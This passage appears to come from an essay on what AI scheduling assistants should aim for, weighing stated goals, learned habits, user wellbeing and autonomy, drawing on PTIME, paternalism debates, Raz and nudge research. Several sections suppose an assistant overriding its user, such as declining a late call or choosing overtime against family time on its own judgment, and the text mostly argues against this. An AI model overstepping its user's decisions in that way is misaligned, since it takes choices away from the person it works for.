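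The scheduling assistant PTIME, developed at SRI International in the 2000s, combined its users' habits with their stated preferences. It was part of CALO, a US defence-funded project to build an assistant that learns. Yorke-Smith (2012) notes in *Evaluating User-Adaptive Systems* that CALO led to the spin-out company Siri, which Apple bought in 2010.

PTIME focused on meeting requests that nobody could satisfy in full, such as ninety minutes on Tuesday afternoon when no gap was that long. A user first ranked seven criteria by importance, including the length of the meeting, who could attend, and whether existing meetings would have to move. PTIME turned this ranking into 28 numbers, one for each criterion and one for each pair of criteria. The numbers for pairs let it represent, for instance, a user who would accept a shorter meeting or a missing colleague, but not both.

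PTIME then displayed a list of possible schedules, typically ten, according to Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*. When the user picked one, the software inferred that the user preferred it to the others and adjusted its numbers. It combined these learned weights with the stated ones:

weight used = α × stated weight + (1 − α) × learned weight

PTIME's designers made α, the weight given to the user's stated preferences, fall over time. Suppose a user rates the importance of leaving existing meetings alone at 0.8, but picks schedules as if it were 0.2. With α at 0.9, PTIME would use 0.74, close to what the user said. With α at 0.2, it would use 0.32, close to what the user did. PTIME would gradually shift from following the user's stated goals to following their habits, without anyone deciding on a particular day that it should.

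Whether this was an improvement is unclear. Berry and colleagues found that the learning worked with simulated users who gave consistent feedback, but they had too little data to show that it worked with people. They also couldn't show that a model built from a user's answers did better than a random one. Users were satisfied anyway, perhaps because one of the first three schedules on the list was usually acceptable. Berry and colleagues suspect that people took the first one that would do. If so, a user who picked the second option had found the first unacceptable but may never have read the seventh. PTIME still learned from the choice as if the user had compared them all. Yorke-Smith later wrote that the project had paid too little attention to whether the assistant was useful and usable.

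### Habits that nobody would choose

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) sees practical advantages in aligning AI with revealed preferences, since the data are available and an agent can react without waiting for instructions. He also raises three problems, all of which apply to calendars.

One problem with following a user's habits is that people sometimes prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a strong bias towards the present. Someone who works until midnight five days a week has a regular habit, and an assistant that follows habits would protect those hours from interruption.

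People also have preferences about what others do. Gabriel's examples concern people's private lives, and he warns that counting such preferences automatically could restrict other people's freedom. In scheduling, a manager might like to meet junior staff at six in the evening. An assistant that follows the manager's habits will keep sending those invitations, and the junior staff's assistants will learn that their users accept them.

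The third problem is that people adapt to what they can get. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that someone with few opportunities and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than someone with a more fortunate start. An employee whose colleagues book over every hour of focused work may stop reserving any. Their calendar will then look like that of someone who enjoys meetings. Oh and Smith's discount for high-ranking colleagues might correct for part of this, but only if the employee still refuses something now and then.

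A defender of habits could accept all three and still say that most behaviour is neither harmful, domineering nor resigned. Morewedge and colleagues object more broadly that ordinary mental short cuts shape the behaviour algorithms learn from. In their example, people save more for retirement when an employer deducts the money automatically from future raises than when it comes out of present income. An algorithm trained only on the first arrangement would infer that people like saving, and one trained only on the second would infer that they dislike it. Similarly, calendar software that sets new meetings to one hour by default may infer that its user likes hour-long meetings.

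Behaviour shows what people want when they choose, but not what they wanted beforehand or think afterwards. Morewedge and colleagues describe Netflix users who fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream something lighter. The researchers don't treat the lighter choice as always wrong, because people may have good reasons for it, such as being too tired after work for news about the economy.

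They also cite an audit of two Facebook algorithms. One learned from what people read in their news feeds, where they choose quickly, and the other learned from whom they had added as friends. The first favoured users' own social groups more. This suggests a different version of the habit view, in which the assistant learns from how a student arranges the week on Sunday and ignores most of what they click at nine on Monday morning. I think this version is more plausible, but it loses one attraction of following habits, because the designer again decides which of the student's choices the assistant should learn from.

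### Urgent work and easy work

Two lines of research suggest how task records in particular might mislead. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee (2018) ran five experiments in which people chose between tasks with different rewards. In one, they chose between a task that earned three chocolates and a similar one that earned five. When both offers stayed open equally long, about 13% of people chose the smaller reward. When the smaller offer expired sooner, about 31% did, although they had enough time to finish either task. The deadline's effect was stronger among people who thought of themselves as busy, and weaker when the researchers drew attention to the rewards.

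Even with only chocolates at stake, over two-thirds of people chose the larger reward, so an assistant that watched them would have ranked the two tasks correctly. But it would have misjudged how much they preferred the better task, which a scheduling assistant needs to know. The student's inbox is also full of requests with short deadlines and small rewards, while the thesis has one deadline in June. Some of the eight hours of email probably reflect this urgency, but the records don't show how many.

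In *Task Selection and Workload*, Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and colleagues (2020) analysed six years of data from a hospital emergency department where doctors had some choice over which patient to see next. As their workload rose, doctors tended to choose easier cases. This seemed to increase the number of patients they treated in a shift, but after the researchers adjusted for case complexity, doctors who favoured easy cases got through less work. Their speed also improved less with experience. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, people also chose easier tasks when their workload rose, partly from fatigue and partly because finishing something felt like progress.

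Doctors who prefer easy cases may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the hospital records alone can't show that the preference caused the lower output. Doctors also choose among the patients who are waiting, whereas the student can plan days ahead. Still, the finding is relevant to what an assistant should learn from a hard week. A busy student makes many choices between tasks, so the record will contain plenty of evidence from the weeks when the student was most likely to choose easy ones. An assistant could give those weeks less weight, much as Oh and Smith did with evidence from full calendars.

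### When the schedule produces its own evidence

All these biases would exist even if the assistant only observed the user. Once it also fills the calendar, it bases this month's schedule on last month's habits, the schedule influences what the user does, and the assistant learns from that behavior.

An invented example shows how this can slow down a change of mind. A student has been writing for one hour a week and now, if left alone, would write for five. Each week the assistant plans the same number of hours as the student wrote the week before. The student ends up somewhere between the plan and their own choice:

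hours written = a × planned hours + (1 − a) × hours the student would choose

Here *a* measures the assistant's authority. At 0 the student ignores the plan, and at 1 the plan settles everything.

| Authority (*a*) | Hours written in week 1 | Week 4 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With moderate authority, the assistant catches up within a month. With an authority of 0.9, the student is still almost an hour and a half short after ten weeks. With an authority of 1, the assistant never detects the change, because it learns only from its own earlier plans, and its predictions are perfect every week.

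The loop can also turn small slips into large ones. Suppose a plan gives the thesis five hours a week, and the student always loses a tenth of the planned writing time to email. If the plan stays at five hours, the student writes 4.5 hours every week. If the assistant resets the plan each week to whatever the student managed the week before, the student writes 4.5 hours in the first week, about 4 in the second, and 1.7 in the tenth. The student's behaviour is the same in both cases, and most of the lost writing time comes from the assistant treating each slip as a new preference.

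Real students would probably notice before week ten, and some would overrule the plan. But the example points to a conflict in the aims of systems like PTIME. In *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues explain that they wanted PTIME to learn unobtrusively, so that users would trust it and let it make more decisions alone. But a decision made by the assistant doesn't show what the user would have chosen, so an assistant that tries to follow the user's habits gets less evidence of them as it gains authority.

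As a partial remedy, PTIME's designers included some schedules that differed from the ones the software rated highest. When a user picked one of these, PTIME got information that it couldn't have got by repeating its best guess. Morewedge and colleagues similarly suggest adding some randomness to recommendations. This is riskier in a calendar than in a list of films, because a user who tries out an unwanted schedule can lose a day to it. Offering the unusual schedule as a draft instead of booking it lets the user reject it before that happens.

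The assistant could also record who made each choice. If the student drags a writing session from Thursday to Saturday morning, that is good evidence that the student prefers to write then. Leaving a session where the assistant put it is much weaker evidence, and an assistant that gave it the same weight would be treating its own guess as the student's preference.

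## The case for promoting the user's wellbeing

People set goals and keep habits partly because they expect their lives to go better that way. On a third view of what a scheduling assistant should aim for, goals and habits matter only because they can improve the user's life, and the assistant should stop following any goal or habit that makes it worse.

Suppose the student's calendar has no free evening for the next three weeks. The student accepted a reading group, extra teaching and a friend's house move one at a time, and each looked manageable when it came up. The assistant has all of these commitments in one place, along with a month of sleep data averaging under six hours a night. If it follows stated goals, it will book thesis writing into the last gap, and it may do the same if it follows habits, because the student now regularly works late. A human secretary who noticed that their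 employer was close to collapse and filled the last free evening without saying anything would be doing the job badly, even if the employer had asked for a full diary.

This view also explains why some goals and habits look like mistakes. A list of goals that leaves out lunch is incomplete because people need to eat, whether or not they write it down. Protecting someone's habit of working until midnight seems wrong because the habit is bad for them. Anyone who makes these criticisms already has some idea of what is good for a person, though that may be no more than what the person would want on reflection.

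### Three theories and a free evening

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for a person in itself and not just as a means to something else, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. In 1984, Derek Parfit divided theories of wellbeing into hedonist, desire and objective list theories, a division that is now standard. These theories can imply different judgments about how good even a single evening is for someone.

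Say the student is free on Thursday and could watch a comedy, draft a section of the thesis, or have dinner with an old friend. The student is tired and expects to enjoy the comedy most. They want to finish the thesis more than anything else this year, and they don't feel like company.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If an assistant is choosing between a comedy and two hours of writing for a student, the comedy is the obvious choice on this view, though the writing could be better if it spared the student a month of dread, because later feelings count too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a long report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, mentions the common objection that meaningful accomplishment seems to be good for people apart from any pleasure it brings.

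On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Some versions give priority to what people want their lives as a whole to be like, which favours working on the thesis. An assistant built on these versions would behave much like one that follows stated goals. Other versions count what people would want if they had all the facts and time to think. A student who knew more about academic careers might want to spend the evening on a job application. Desire theories have trouble accounting for things that would be good for someone who has never thought to want them, such as a choir the student would love but has never considered joining.

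Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and close relationships, are good for people whatever they feel about them. On this view, if the student has seen no friends for weeks, the assistant should suggest dinner with one. But somebody has to write the list and decide whether the assistant can override a user who disagrees with it. For scheduling software, a product team would probably make those decisions for millions of strangers.

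An assistant doesn't need to settle this dispute to protect the user's sleep. Exhausted people enjoy less, get less done and are worse company, so a month of five-hour nights is bad on all of these theories. The theories disagree about how to spend a free evening, so the assistant has less reason to prefer its own answer there. Being overruled is also a loss for the user. Self-determination theory, from psychology, treats autonomy as one of the things people need to do well, so an assistant that takes over a decision has to make up for that loss before the user is better off.

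### Preferences inside a wellbeing target

In their chapter on wellbeing, Gabriel and colleagues argue that assistants should not harm their users' wellbeing, but take no position on whether assistants should try to improve it. They recommend that assistants work out what users want and ask for feedback. They also recommend distinguishing short-term from long-term preferences, and revealed preferences from those users would have if they were well informed and had thought carefully. An assistant that has only revealed preferences to go on may satisfy immediate wishes at the expense of the user's longer-term good, particularly if its maker earns more from products that people like using.

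One suggestion is for the assistant to offer several plans with different trade-offs. A student could compare a week with a finished draft and no evening off against a week with a dinner and half a draft. This works well when the student is undecided, but it helps less when the student has clearly asked to write and the assistant estimates that rest would be better. Gabriel and colleagues say that assistants should support users' long-term wellbeing while respecting their stated wishes. They call the balance between short-term wishes and long-term wellbeing one of the most important open questions in assistant design.

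They also ask developers to be open about which idea of wellbeing a product is based on, and not to impose a single idea on every culture. OpenAI's and Meta's descriptions of their agents' goals are too vague to meet that standard.

### Declining a late meeting

Suppose a colleague abroad invites a student to a call at 10:30 on Wednesday night. The student has slept five hours a night since Sunday and teaches at eight on Thursday morning. The assistant declines the call. It might do this because the student told it in September to refuse anything after nine, or because it decided by itself that sleep matters more than the call, even though the student has never mentioned evenings.

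Without the instruction, this is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good. John Stuart Mill rejected paternalism towards adults in *On Liberty* (1859). Dworkin's *Paternalism* starts from Mill's principle that the only acceptable reason for restricting someone's liberty is to protect other people. Mill was writing about laws and social pressure, which are much harder to escape than an app. Still, the student may lose a real option if the colleague gives the slot to somebody else before the student finds out.

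Under Mill's principle, the September instruction makes the refusal acceptable, because the assistant is carrying out the student's own decision. Without that instruction, the assistant should not decline the invitation, however tired the student is. The answer might change if the student had to drive a minibus of schoolchildren at six the next morning, because the lost sleep would then endanger others.

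Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, defended a position that allows slightly more. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes his conclusion that the state may stop people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if it has to step in temporarily to find out whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this position, called soft paternalism, with Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If nobody present speaks his language, a soft paternalist would hold him back by force. If he turned out to know about the damage and still wanted to cross, they would have to let him cross.

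The student may be in a similar position if they haven't noticed that mid-afternoon in the colleague's city is half past ten at home. But the assistant shares a language with the student and can point out the time and the early class, so it almost never has the excuse the people at the bridge had for using force. A soft paternalist would therefore want it to hold the invitation and ask. With the September instruction in place, the assistant could decline straight away, since nothing suggests the student made the rule in ignorance.

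Hard paternalists would sometimes interfere even with informed and voluntary choices. On this view, if the benefit was large enough, the assistant might decline the call without any instruction, or even after the student had said they wanted to take it. Arneson reads Dworkin as accepting restrictions that improve a person's ability to lead a rationally ordered life. Months of lost sleep would damage that ability, but one late call would barely affect it, so this argument at most supports acting against a long pattern of late calls.

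Thaddeus Pope, a legal scholar, sets out seven conditions for justified hard paternalism and answers several standard objections to it. Two of these objections are that people are usually the best judges of their own good and that they develop by making choices. Both seem strong here. The student may know that the colleague is about to offer them a job, even though nothing in the calendar shows it. And a student whose software turns down every late call doesn't get to practice declining calls themselves.

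Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a different test in *Nudge* (2008). In a passage that Sugden quotes, they say that their nudges should make people better off, "as judged by themselves". A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented, without removing options or making them much more costly. Declining outright goes further than a nudge, but the test can still apply to it. Given the September instruction, the refusal passes as long as the student still stands by the rule. If there were no such instruction, the assistant would have to predict what the student would say.

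Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, separates cases in which it is easier or harder to predict whether a nudge will leave people better off by their own judgment. If people already have a clear preference, the nudge only has to help them satisfy it. An example would be a student who wants to sleep and has overlooked the time difference. Sunstein also considers people with self-control problems, such as a student who accepts late calls and regrets them every morning.

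The test gives less guidance when people would be content with either outcome, or when the nudge itself forms the preference. If the assistant refused late calls for a month, the student might be glad of the quiet evenings, but the same student might be just as glad to have made friends abroad if it had allowed the calls. Either policy would then pass. Sugden (2017) makes a related complaint, that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their test.

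Earlier consent makes the refusal acceptable on all of these standards, but vague consent shouldn't count for much. A student who forbids meetings after nine can predict what the assistant will do, but one who ticks a box marked "protect my wellbeing" may expect reminders to stretch and be surprised when the assistant declines a colleague's meeting. The assistant could make the consent more specific by showing the student that they sleep badly after late calls and offering to refuse such calls in future. If the student agrees, the assistant will be following a stated goal instead of its own guess about their wellbeing.

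### Judging wellbeing from a calendar

To promote a user's wellbeing, an assistant needs some way to tell how the user is doing. Researchers either ask people to rate their own lives or record observable things such as income and health. Both methods rely on proxies, since no instrument detects pleasure directly, and Gabriel and colleagues warn that the easiest proxies to collect are often poor. They cite a study of people near the end of life in which illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported wellbeing. If serious illness is such a weak guide to how people rate their lives, the number of meetings on a user's calendar is unlikely to be a much better one.

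A less ambitious measure is the U-index, which tracks how much time a person spends in an unpleasant state. An assistant could try to reduce unpleasant time without a theory of a flourishing life. But drafting a thesis can be unpleasant for hours at a time, and an assistant that minimised the U-index might cancel most of the writing sessions.

Even a fairly accurate detector would give many false warnings if the condition it looked for was uncommon. In an invented example, the student is exhausted on 10 evenings out of 100. The assistant recognises 80% of those evenings and wrongly infers exhaustion on 20% of the other 90. It will then flag 8 bad evenings and 18 good ones, so more than two-thirds of its warnings will be false. Clearing the calendar each time would disrupt 18 good evenings to help with 8 bad ones, whereas asking first would mean 26 short interruptions.

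Even asking users how they feel can do some harm. *Fitting the Message to the Moment* (Rao, Taj and colleagues, 2025) describes a week-long trial of calendar-based stress messages with eight university students, all at least moderately stressed. Each day the system picked one event from a student's calendar, asked shortly beforehand how they felt, and used the language model GPT-4 to adapt a stress-reduction exercise that experts had written. One student had been looking forward to an event, but began to wonder whether they were anxious after a message asked if they felt excited, anxious or a mix of both.

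Students also complained about messages for routine events, though one found it helpful to stop and think for a moment. The system chose events at random, so these complaints don't show that a language model can't recognise a stressful event. A more telling error was an exercise for performing in a show that the student was only going to watch. Some students blamed their own calendar entries, which were full of acronyms and shorthand that another person might not have understood either. Rao and colleagues suggest asking a few targeted questions at quiet moments to fill in what the calendar leaves out.

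Someone with a packed calendar may still be doing well. In *It's Messy...But I Feel Balanced*, Ng, Campos-Muñiz and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Singapore who combined flexible paid work with caring for relatives to record their routines, then interviewed them. One, a graphic designer with two children, avoided scheduling apps and did whatever was most urgent. She called her routine very messy, but said that it gave her more time with her children and that she felt quite balanced. Another answered work messages during her child's play dates because otherwise she couldn't have been there.

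Software that treated interruptions and overlapping tasks as signs of strain would probably misjudge both women. If it then separated their work from their family time, it might remove the flexibility that made their weeks bearable. Ng and colleagues argue that technology for such workers should help them see and reflect on their own rhythms, not just schedule or optimise their time.

But the designer also said that she didn't feel she was growing, and that her career would have to wait until her children were older. As with the employee who stops reserving time for focused work, her contentment may partly reflect how few options she had. Some recruits also dropped out of the study because work and caring left them too little time for it, so the people who were coping worst may be missing. The designer may be doing well on a hedonist theory, but she would be doing less well on an objective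 list theory that includes accomplishment. Better data about her week wouldn't settle which theory the assistant should use.

### What planning does for people

People who plan their time tend to have greater wellbeing. *Does time management work?* (Aeon, Faber and Panaccio, 2021) reported correlations from a combined analysis of 158 studies with about 54,000 participants.

| What the studies compared with time management | Number of studies | Correlation |
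|---|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing | 30 | 0.31 |
| Life satisfaction | 9 | 0.43 |
| Job satisfaction | 11 | 0.25 |
| Distress | 58 | −0.22 |
| Performance at work | 21 | 0.26 |

Aeon and colleagues conclude that time management may do more for wellbeing than for performance. Its correlation with wellbeing is moderate. Squaring that correlation shows that differences in time management account for about 10% of the differences in wellbeing. The results also varied widely between studies.

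Most of the studies measured everything at one point in time, so they can't show that planning made people happier. People who are doing well may find it easier to plan. Conscientious people were much more likely to manage their time (a correlation of 0.45), and their conscientiousness may help them in other ways. Some questionnaires also counted feeling in control of one's time as part of time management, and that feeling is already close to wellbeing. Aeon and colleagues cite experiments in which time-management training raised wellbeing without improving performance, which is better evidence that planning itself helps. However, students made up most of the participants in an earlier review of 35 studies, according to *Effects of time management interventions on mental health and wellbeing factors*, a plan for a new review.

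A bigger difficulty for scheduling assistants is that the people studied were managing their own time. Aeon and colleagues define time management as structuring time, protecting it and adapting it when conditions change, and an assistant can do all of that for its user. People may benefit because their week is in better order, in which case they should still benefit when software does the ordering. But if they benefit because they feel in control, software that makes the decisions could reduce that benefit even as it tidies their calendar. The training experiments give some support to the second explanation, because the training made people feel more in control of their time.

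Planning can also spoil activities meant to restore people. *The Calendar Mindset* (Tonietto and Malkoc, 2016) reports 13 studies of scheduled leisure, many using imaginary calendars. In one, 68 students imagined going for frozen yogurt with a friend. Those who imagined arranging it two days earlier rated it 5.0 out of 9 for feeling like work, compared with 3.4 for those who imagined running into the friend and going at once. Setting a time made no clear difference to chores such as taking a car to be washed.

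Fixed times seemed to be the problem, because people who imagined a rough plan with no set hour looked forward to the yogurt about as much as those who went on impulse. Tonietto and Malkoc tested this with real breaks during final exams, giving out 148 tickets for free coffee and a cookie. Some students chose an exact time, and others could come any time within a two-hour window.

| | Exact time | Two-hour window |
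|---|---|---|
| Students given a ticket | 67 | 81 |
| Came for the break | 49% | 26% |
| Average enjoyment, from 1 to 9 | 6.5 | 7.6 |

Students given an exact time enjoyed the break less than those given a window, but nearly twice as many took it. If a missed break counts as no enjoyment, which is 1 on the scale, the exact time produced an average gain of 2.7 points per ticket and the window produced 1.7. By that measure the exact time did more good overall, though some students who missed the break may have had a better one elsewhere.

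The gap in enjoyment may also have arisen because only the keenest students used the looser tickets, while appointments also brought in students who were less interested in coffee. Tonietto and Malkoc found no significant differences in how long the students had been studying or how long they had waited since getting the ticket, but neither of those measures how much somebody wanted a break. In another of their studies, people who made an appointment to watch a funny video enjoyed it slightly less than people who watched at once (5.4 out of 7, against 5.8). Some of those with appointments never came back to watch, and if they were the least keen, the true gap would be larger.

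These were short treats, and Tonietto and Malkoc caution against applying the results to holidays or to people with very little to do. For an ordinary evening, Malkoc advises in Ohio State News' *3 research-based ways to maximize the fun of leisure activities* planning leisure for "after work" rather than six o'clock, with nothing straight after it. The same two researchers also distinguish between getting as much done as possible and getting things done as satisfyingly as possible (World Economic Forum, 2018). An assistant that packs a free evening with a run, a film and a call home gets a lot done but may make the evening less satisfying.

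Loose plans are easy to put off, however, as the unused coffee tickets suggest. An assistant could keep meetings and thesis work out of Thursday evening without deciding what the student does with it. If the student then spent several free evenings in a row on email, the assistant could suggest a definite time for dinner with the friend, even though dinner might then feel a little more like an appointment.

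## The case for proposing and letting the user decide

Someone could agree with an assistant's goal and still object to the assistant acting on it without the user's approval. On this view, deciding how to spend one's time is part of running one's own life. The assistant can find free hours, point out clashes and draft one or more schedules for the week, but the user decides which schedule to follow, if any.

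The case for letting the user decide holds even when the assistant judges well. Suppose it correctly predicts that a student with a free Thursday would enjoy dinner with an old friend more than the student expects. The student has the same good evening whether the assistant books the dinner or only mentions that the two haven't met since August and the student then calls the friend. But in the second case, the student has also chosen to put the friendship ahead of a section of the thesis. People become loyal friends or serious scholars partly by making such choices, and they lose that opportunity if an assistant chooses for them.

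If even Infante and colleagues' SuperReasoner can get stuck choosing between cake and fruit, then some questions about how to spend a free evening have no right answer for software to find, however much data it collects. An assistant that fills the evening anyway is making up a priority. The student may be making one up too, but should be the one to choose because they have to live by it.

### What the user hands over

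In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher offers a framework for deciding which tasks to give to software. He compares assistants with older aids to thinking, such as notebooks and calculators, and points out that these change a person's task as well as reducing it. Someone doing sums on paper no longer has to hold the numbers in their head, but does have to set them out properly. Similarly, a student with a scheduling assistant has to check the assistant's schedule instead of making one.

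One worry is that the student will get worse at arranging hours. Danaher takes this argument from the writer Nicholas Carr, who relies on experiments with a logic puzzle about getting missionaries safely across a river. People whose software showed them the permitted moves solved the puzzle faster at first, but people without these prompts did better in the long run. They made fewer wrong moves and, eight months later, remembered more about how to solve it.

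Danaher accepts that skills fade but doesn't think this is always a loss. His bank's software sorts his spending and suggests a budget, so he no longer keeps track of it in his head. He saves more money and doesn't miss the work. He thinks losing a skill matters if the person values the task for its own sake or is likely to have to do without the software one day. He thinks losing access completely is fairly rare, though Clockwise's customers might be an exception.

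Scheduling involves both finding time for things and deciding which things to accept. Fitting a haircut between two lectures is a chore, and few people would mind getting worse at it. Getting worse at deciding whether to join a third committee matters more, because someone who stops practising may find it difficult to refuse anything in person, where the assistant can't help.

Danaher also cites research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir suggesting that people short of something, including time, focus so much on the shortage that they think less well about everything else. Software that takes over some of their work could free them to deal with the cause of the shortage. The people with the fullest calendars may therefore gain most from an assistant that acts without asking first.

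Danaher uses three conditions for autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz. People choose autonomously if they can understand the reasons for their choice, have enough worthwhile options, and are free from coercion and manipulation. A user who accepts a single drafted week every Sunday without reading it may not meet the first condition, but one who compares several drafts still exercises some judgement. Danaher thinks assistants can help with the second condition, since people with too many options can get stuck. He considers manipulation the most serious threat to autonomy.

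His framework has a separate principle for relationships, based on Evan Selinger's criticism of apps that send affectionate messages automatically. Some acts matter to us because the other person is paying attention when they do them. A text saying "arrived safely" is just as useful if an app sends it, but a declaration of love may not be. This suggests that an assistant can reasonably find a free half-hour for the student to call their mother, but if it also decides that one call a month is enough, it has taken over the part she would care about.

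One objection is that people already make many of these decisions without thinking, which Danaher calls the paradox of internal automaticity. A student who has accepted the same Monday meeting for two years hasn't recently decided to attend it, so it isn't clear what they would lose if software accepted it for them. One answer is that people control their own routines better than they control a company's software. Danaher doubts that this is a strong answer, because many routines also come from outside, such as automatic deference to superiors, and an employee who always says yes to the boss is no freer for doing it without software.

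The philosopher Benjamin Lange has since raised a problem that applies even when the user stops to think. In *AI agents* (2025), an interview published by his university, LMU, he calls it "Who speaks first?" If people start saying that their agent suggested something and they agreed, he doubts that they are still taking part in the decision rather than only confirming what sounds plausible. Danaher's advice that users should keep a veto doesn't solve this, because a veto comes after the suggestion. A simple remedy would be for the student to name the week's two most important things before seeing the draft.

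### Training the user's judgement

An assistant that leaves decisions to its user could also help the user make better ones. Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff use the term "boost" for an intervention that trains a person's competence, as opposed to a nudge. A boost works only if the person cooperates, and the benefit should last after the intervention ends.

Danaher reports a similar distinction that David Krakauer draws between the abacus and the calculator. Skilled abacus users can do sums without the abacus because they have learned to picture it, whereas people who rely on calculators are no better at arithmetic without them.

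Most planners correct a user's time estimates without teaching the user to estimate better. Stojcheski and colleagues' software, for example, lengthens the estimate, and the user never needs to learn why. A planner could instead ask a student to guess how long a chapter will take, show how long the last three took, and let the student revise the guess. If the student's guesses improved, they would stay better even if the company behind the planner closed.

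*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 paper on self-regulation, offers the untested prediction that nudges suit behaviour that continues by itself once someone has chosen it, while boosts suit behaviour that a person has to produce again each time. The student can block meetings after nine at night by changing a setting once, but sitting down to write takes effort every Thursday, so this rule would favour a boost for the writing.

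There is also little reason to expect large benefits from boosts. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled results on incentives, nudges and boosts from 269 meta-analyses, covering 6,327 randomised trials. The average effect was 0.17 standard deviations, or 0.06 after correcting for missing unfavourable results. Those figures combine all three methods, so boosts alone could do better or worse. Boosts also take time, and a student with no free evening for three weeks may just want the chapter estimate to be right.

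### Booking a dentist and choosing between family and overtime

Asking about everything has a drawback as well, and Raz's work on authority helps to show when the user should accept it. *The Problem of Authority* (2006) revises Raz's earlier account of what could justify submitting one's will to someone else's. He calls this account the service conception, because an authority has to serve the people it directs.

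Raz's description of following an authority applies to calendars, even though he defines authority as a right to be obeyed, which nobody would claim for a calendar. He holds that a directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons for and against an action, whereas advice only adds one more reason. A student who sees "dentist, 10.40" and goes, without reconsidering whether Tuesday is the best day, is treating the calendar entry as a directive.

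*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out Raz's conditions for legitimate authority. People must act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by judging alone. On the matter in question, acting on those reasons must also be more important than deciding for oneself. Finally, the authority must base its directives on its own attempt to weigh those reasons.

Booking a dentist appointment easily meets these conditions. The student already has good reasons to go, including a check-up eight months overdue. Left alone, the student would probably put it off again or choose a time that clashes with a seminar. The assistant can see every gap in the calendar and the travel time on either side. Hardly anybody thinks that choosing between 10.40 and 11.20 themselves gives them more control over their life. So the assistant can book the appointment, provided it chose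 the time for the student's sake and not because the dentist paid for the referral.

Suppose a nurse could either work overtime on Saturday or go to her daughter's swimming gala. An assistant today would probably fail the first condition, because it has her hourly rate and the date her rent is due but no record that her daughter nearly gave up swimming in the spring.

A better assistant might meet Raz's first condition. If it had records of a hundred past Saturdays and could predict more accurately than the nurse which choice she would regret, she would act better on her own reasons by following it. But Raz's second condition would still count against letting it decide. He thinks autonomous people are "part creators of their own moral world", a phrase Kirby quotes, because some things become valuable to them through the commitments they make. Choosing between work and family is a clear example.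 The daughter might also feel differently about her mother's presence if she learned that software had made the decision.

The assistant could help the nurse without taking the decision away from her. Before she decides whether to go to the gala, it could tell her that she has missed the last two. Once she has decided to go, it could turn down the shift and work out when she needs to leave the house.

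The two cases are harder to distinguish over a whole year. Each dentist's appointment, parcel collection and car service may be trivial, but if the assistant puts all of them between three and five in the afternoon, the nurse will stop collecting her daughter from school without having chosen to. An assistant that applied Raz's conditions to one event at a time would find nothing wrong. It would have to consider the combined effect of its small decisions and ask her about that.

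Kirby also finds that Raz's writings conflict on whether people must be able to tell that an authority meets the conditions. In some passages Raz says they must be able to tell, after as much inquiry as the importance of the matter warrants. Kirby argues that following an authority is compatible with relying on oneself only if this requirement holds. Raz makes the same point about advice and "technical devices", since people use their own judgement when they decide to trust them.

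The requirement seems reasonable for software. The student can check a dentist's appointment in a few seconds and, after five or six good ones, has reason to trust the next. Nobody could check so quickly whether an assistant was right to prefer overtime to galas. Raz also gives consent only a small role, so clicking "allow" during set-up wouldn't give the assistant legitimate authority over either decision.

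### How strongly a draft steers its reader

People who favour proposals can let the assistant book a dentist appointment on its own and still insist that it ask before scheduling anything on a Saturday. Their position assumes that someone who receives a proposal remains in charge of the decision. But a draft schedule for the week is a kind of default, and researchers have long thought that defaults strongly influence what people choose.

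Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, that would put the average person with the default ahead of about 75% of people without it. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications on nudges of all kinds and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, which would put the average nudged person ahead of about 67% of people who weren't nudged.

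These averages are probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) reports that Mertens and colleagues' average fell to 0.31 when they allowed for a moderate amount of this publication bias. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues thought the bias was severe. They reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias, then repeated the analysis using only the most precise estimate from each study.

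| Kind of nudge | Average before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Giving information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Changing the structure of the choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Helping people follow through | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A drafted calendar falls under the row on structure, where the evidence is undecided. Even with the most precise estimates, the plausible range is zero to 0.49, so a draft could have almost no influence or a considerable amount.

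Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero can hide large effects. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive. The correction methods assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies that many nudges backfire and are never published. That may be true, but the data would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few worked well. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, nudges that move people in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26. Replication Index estimates that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

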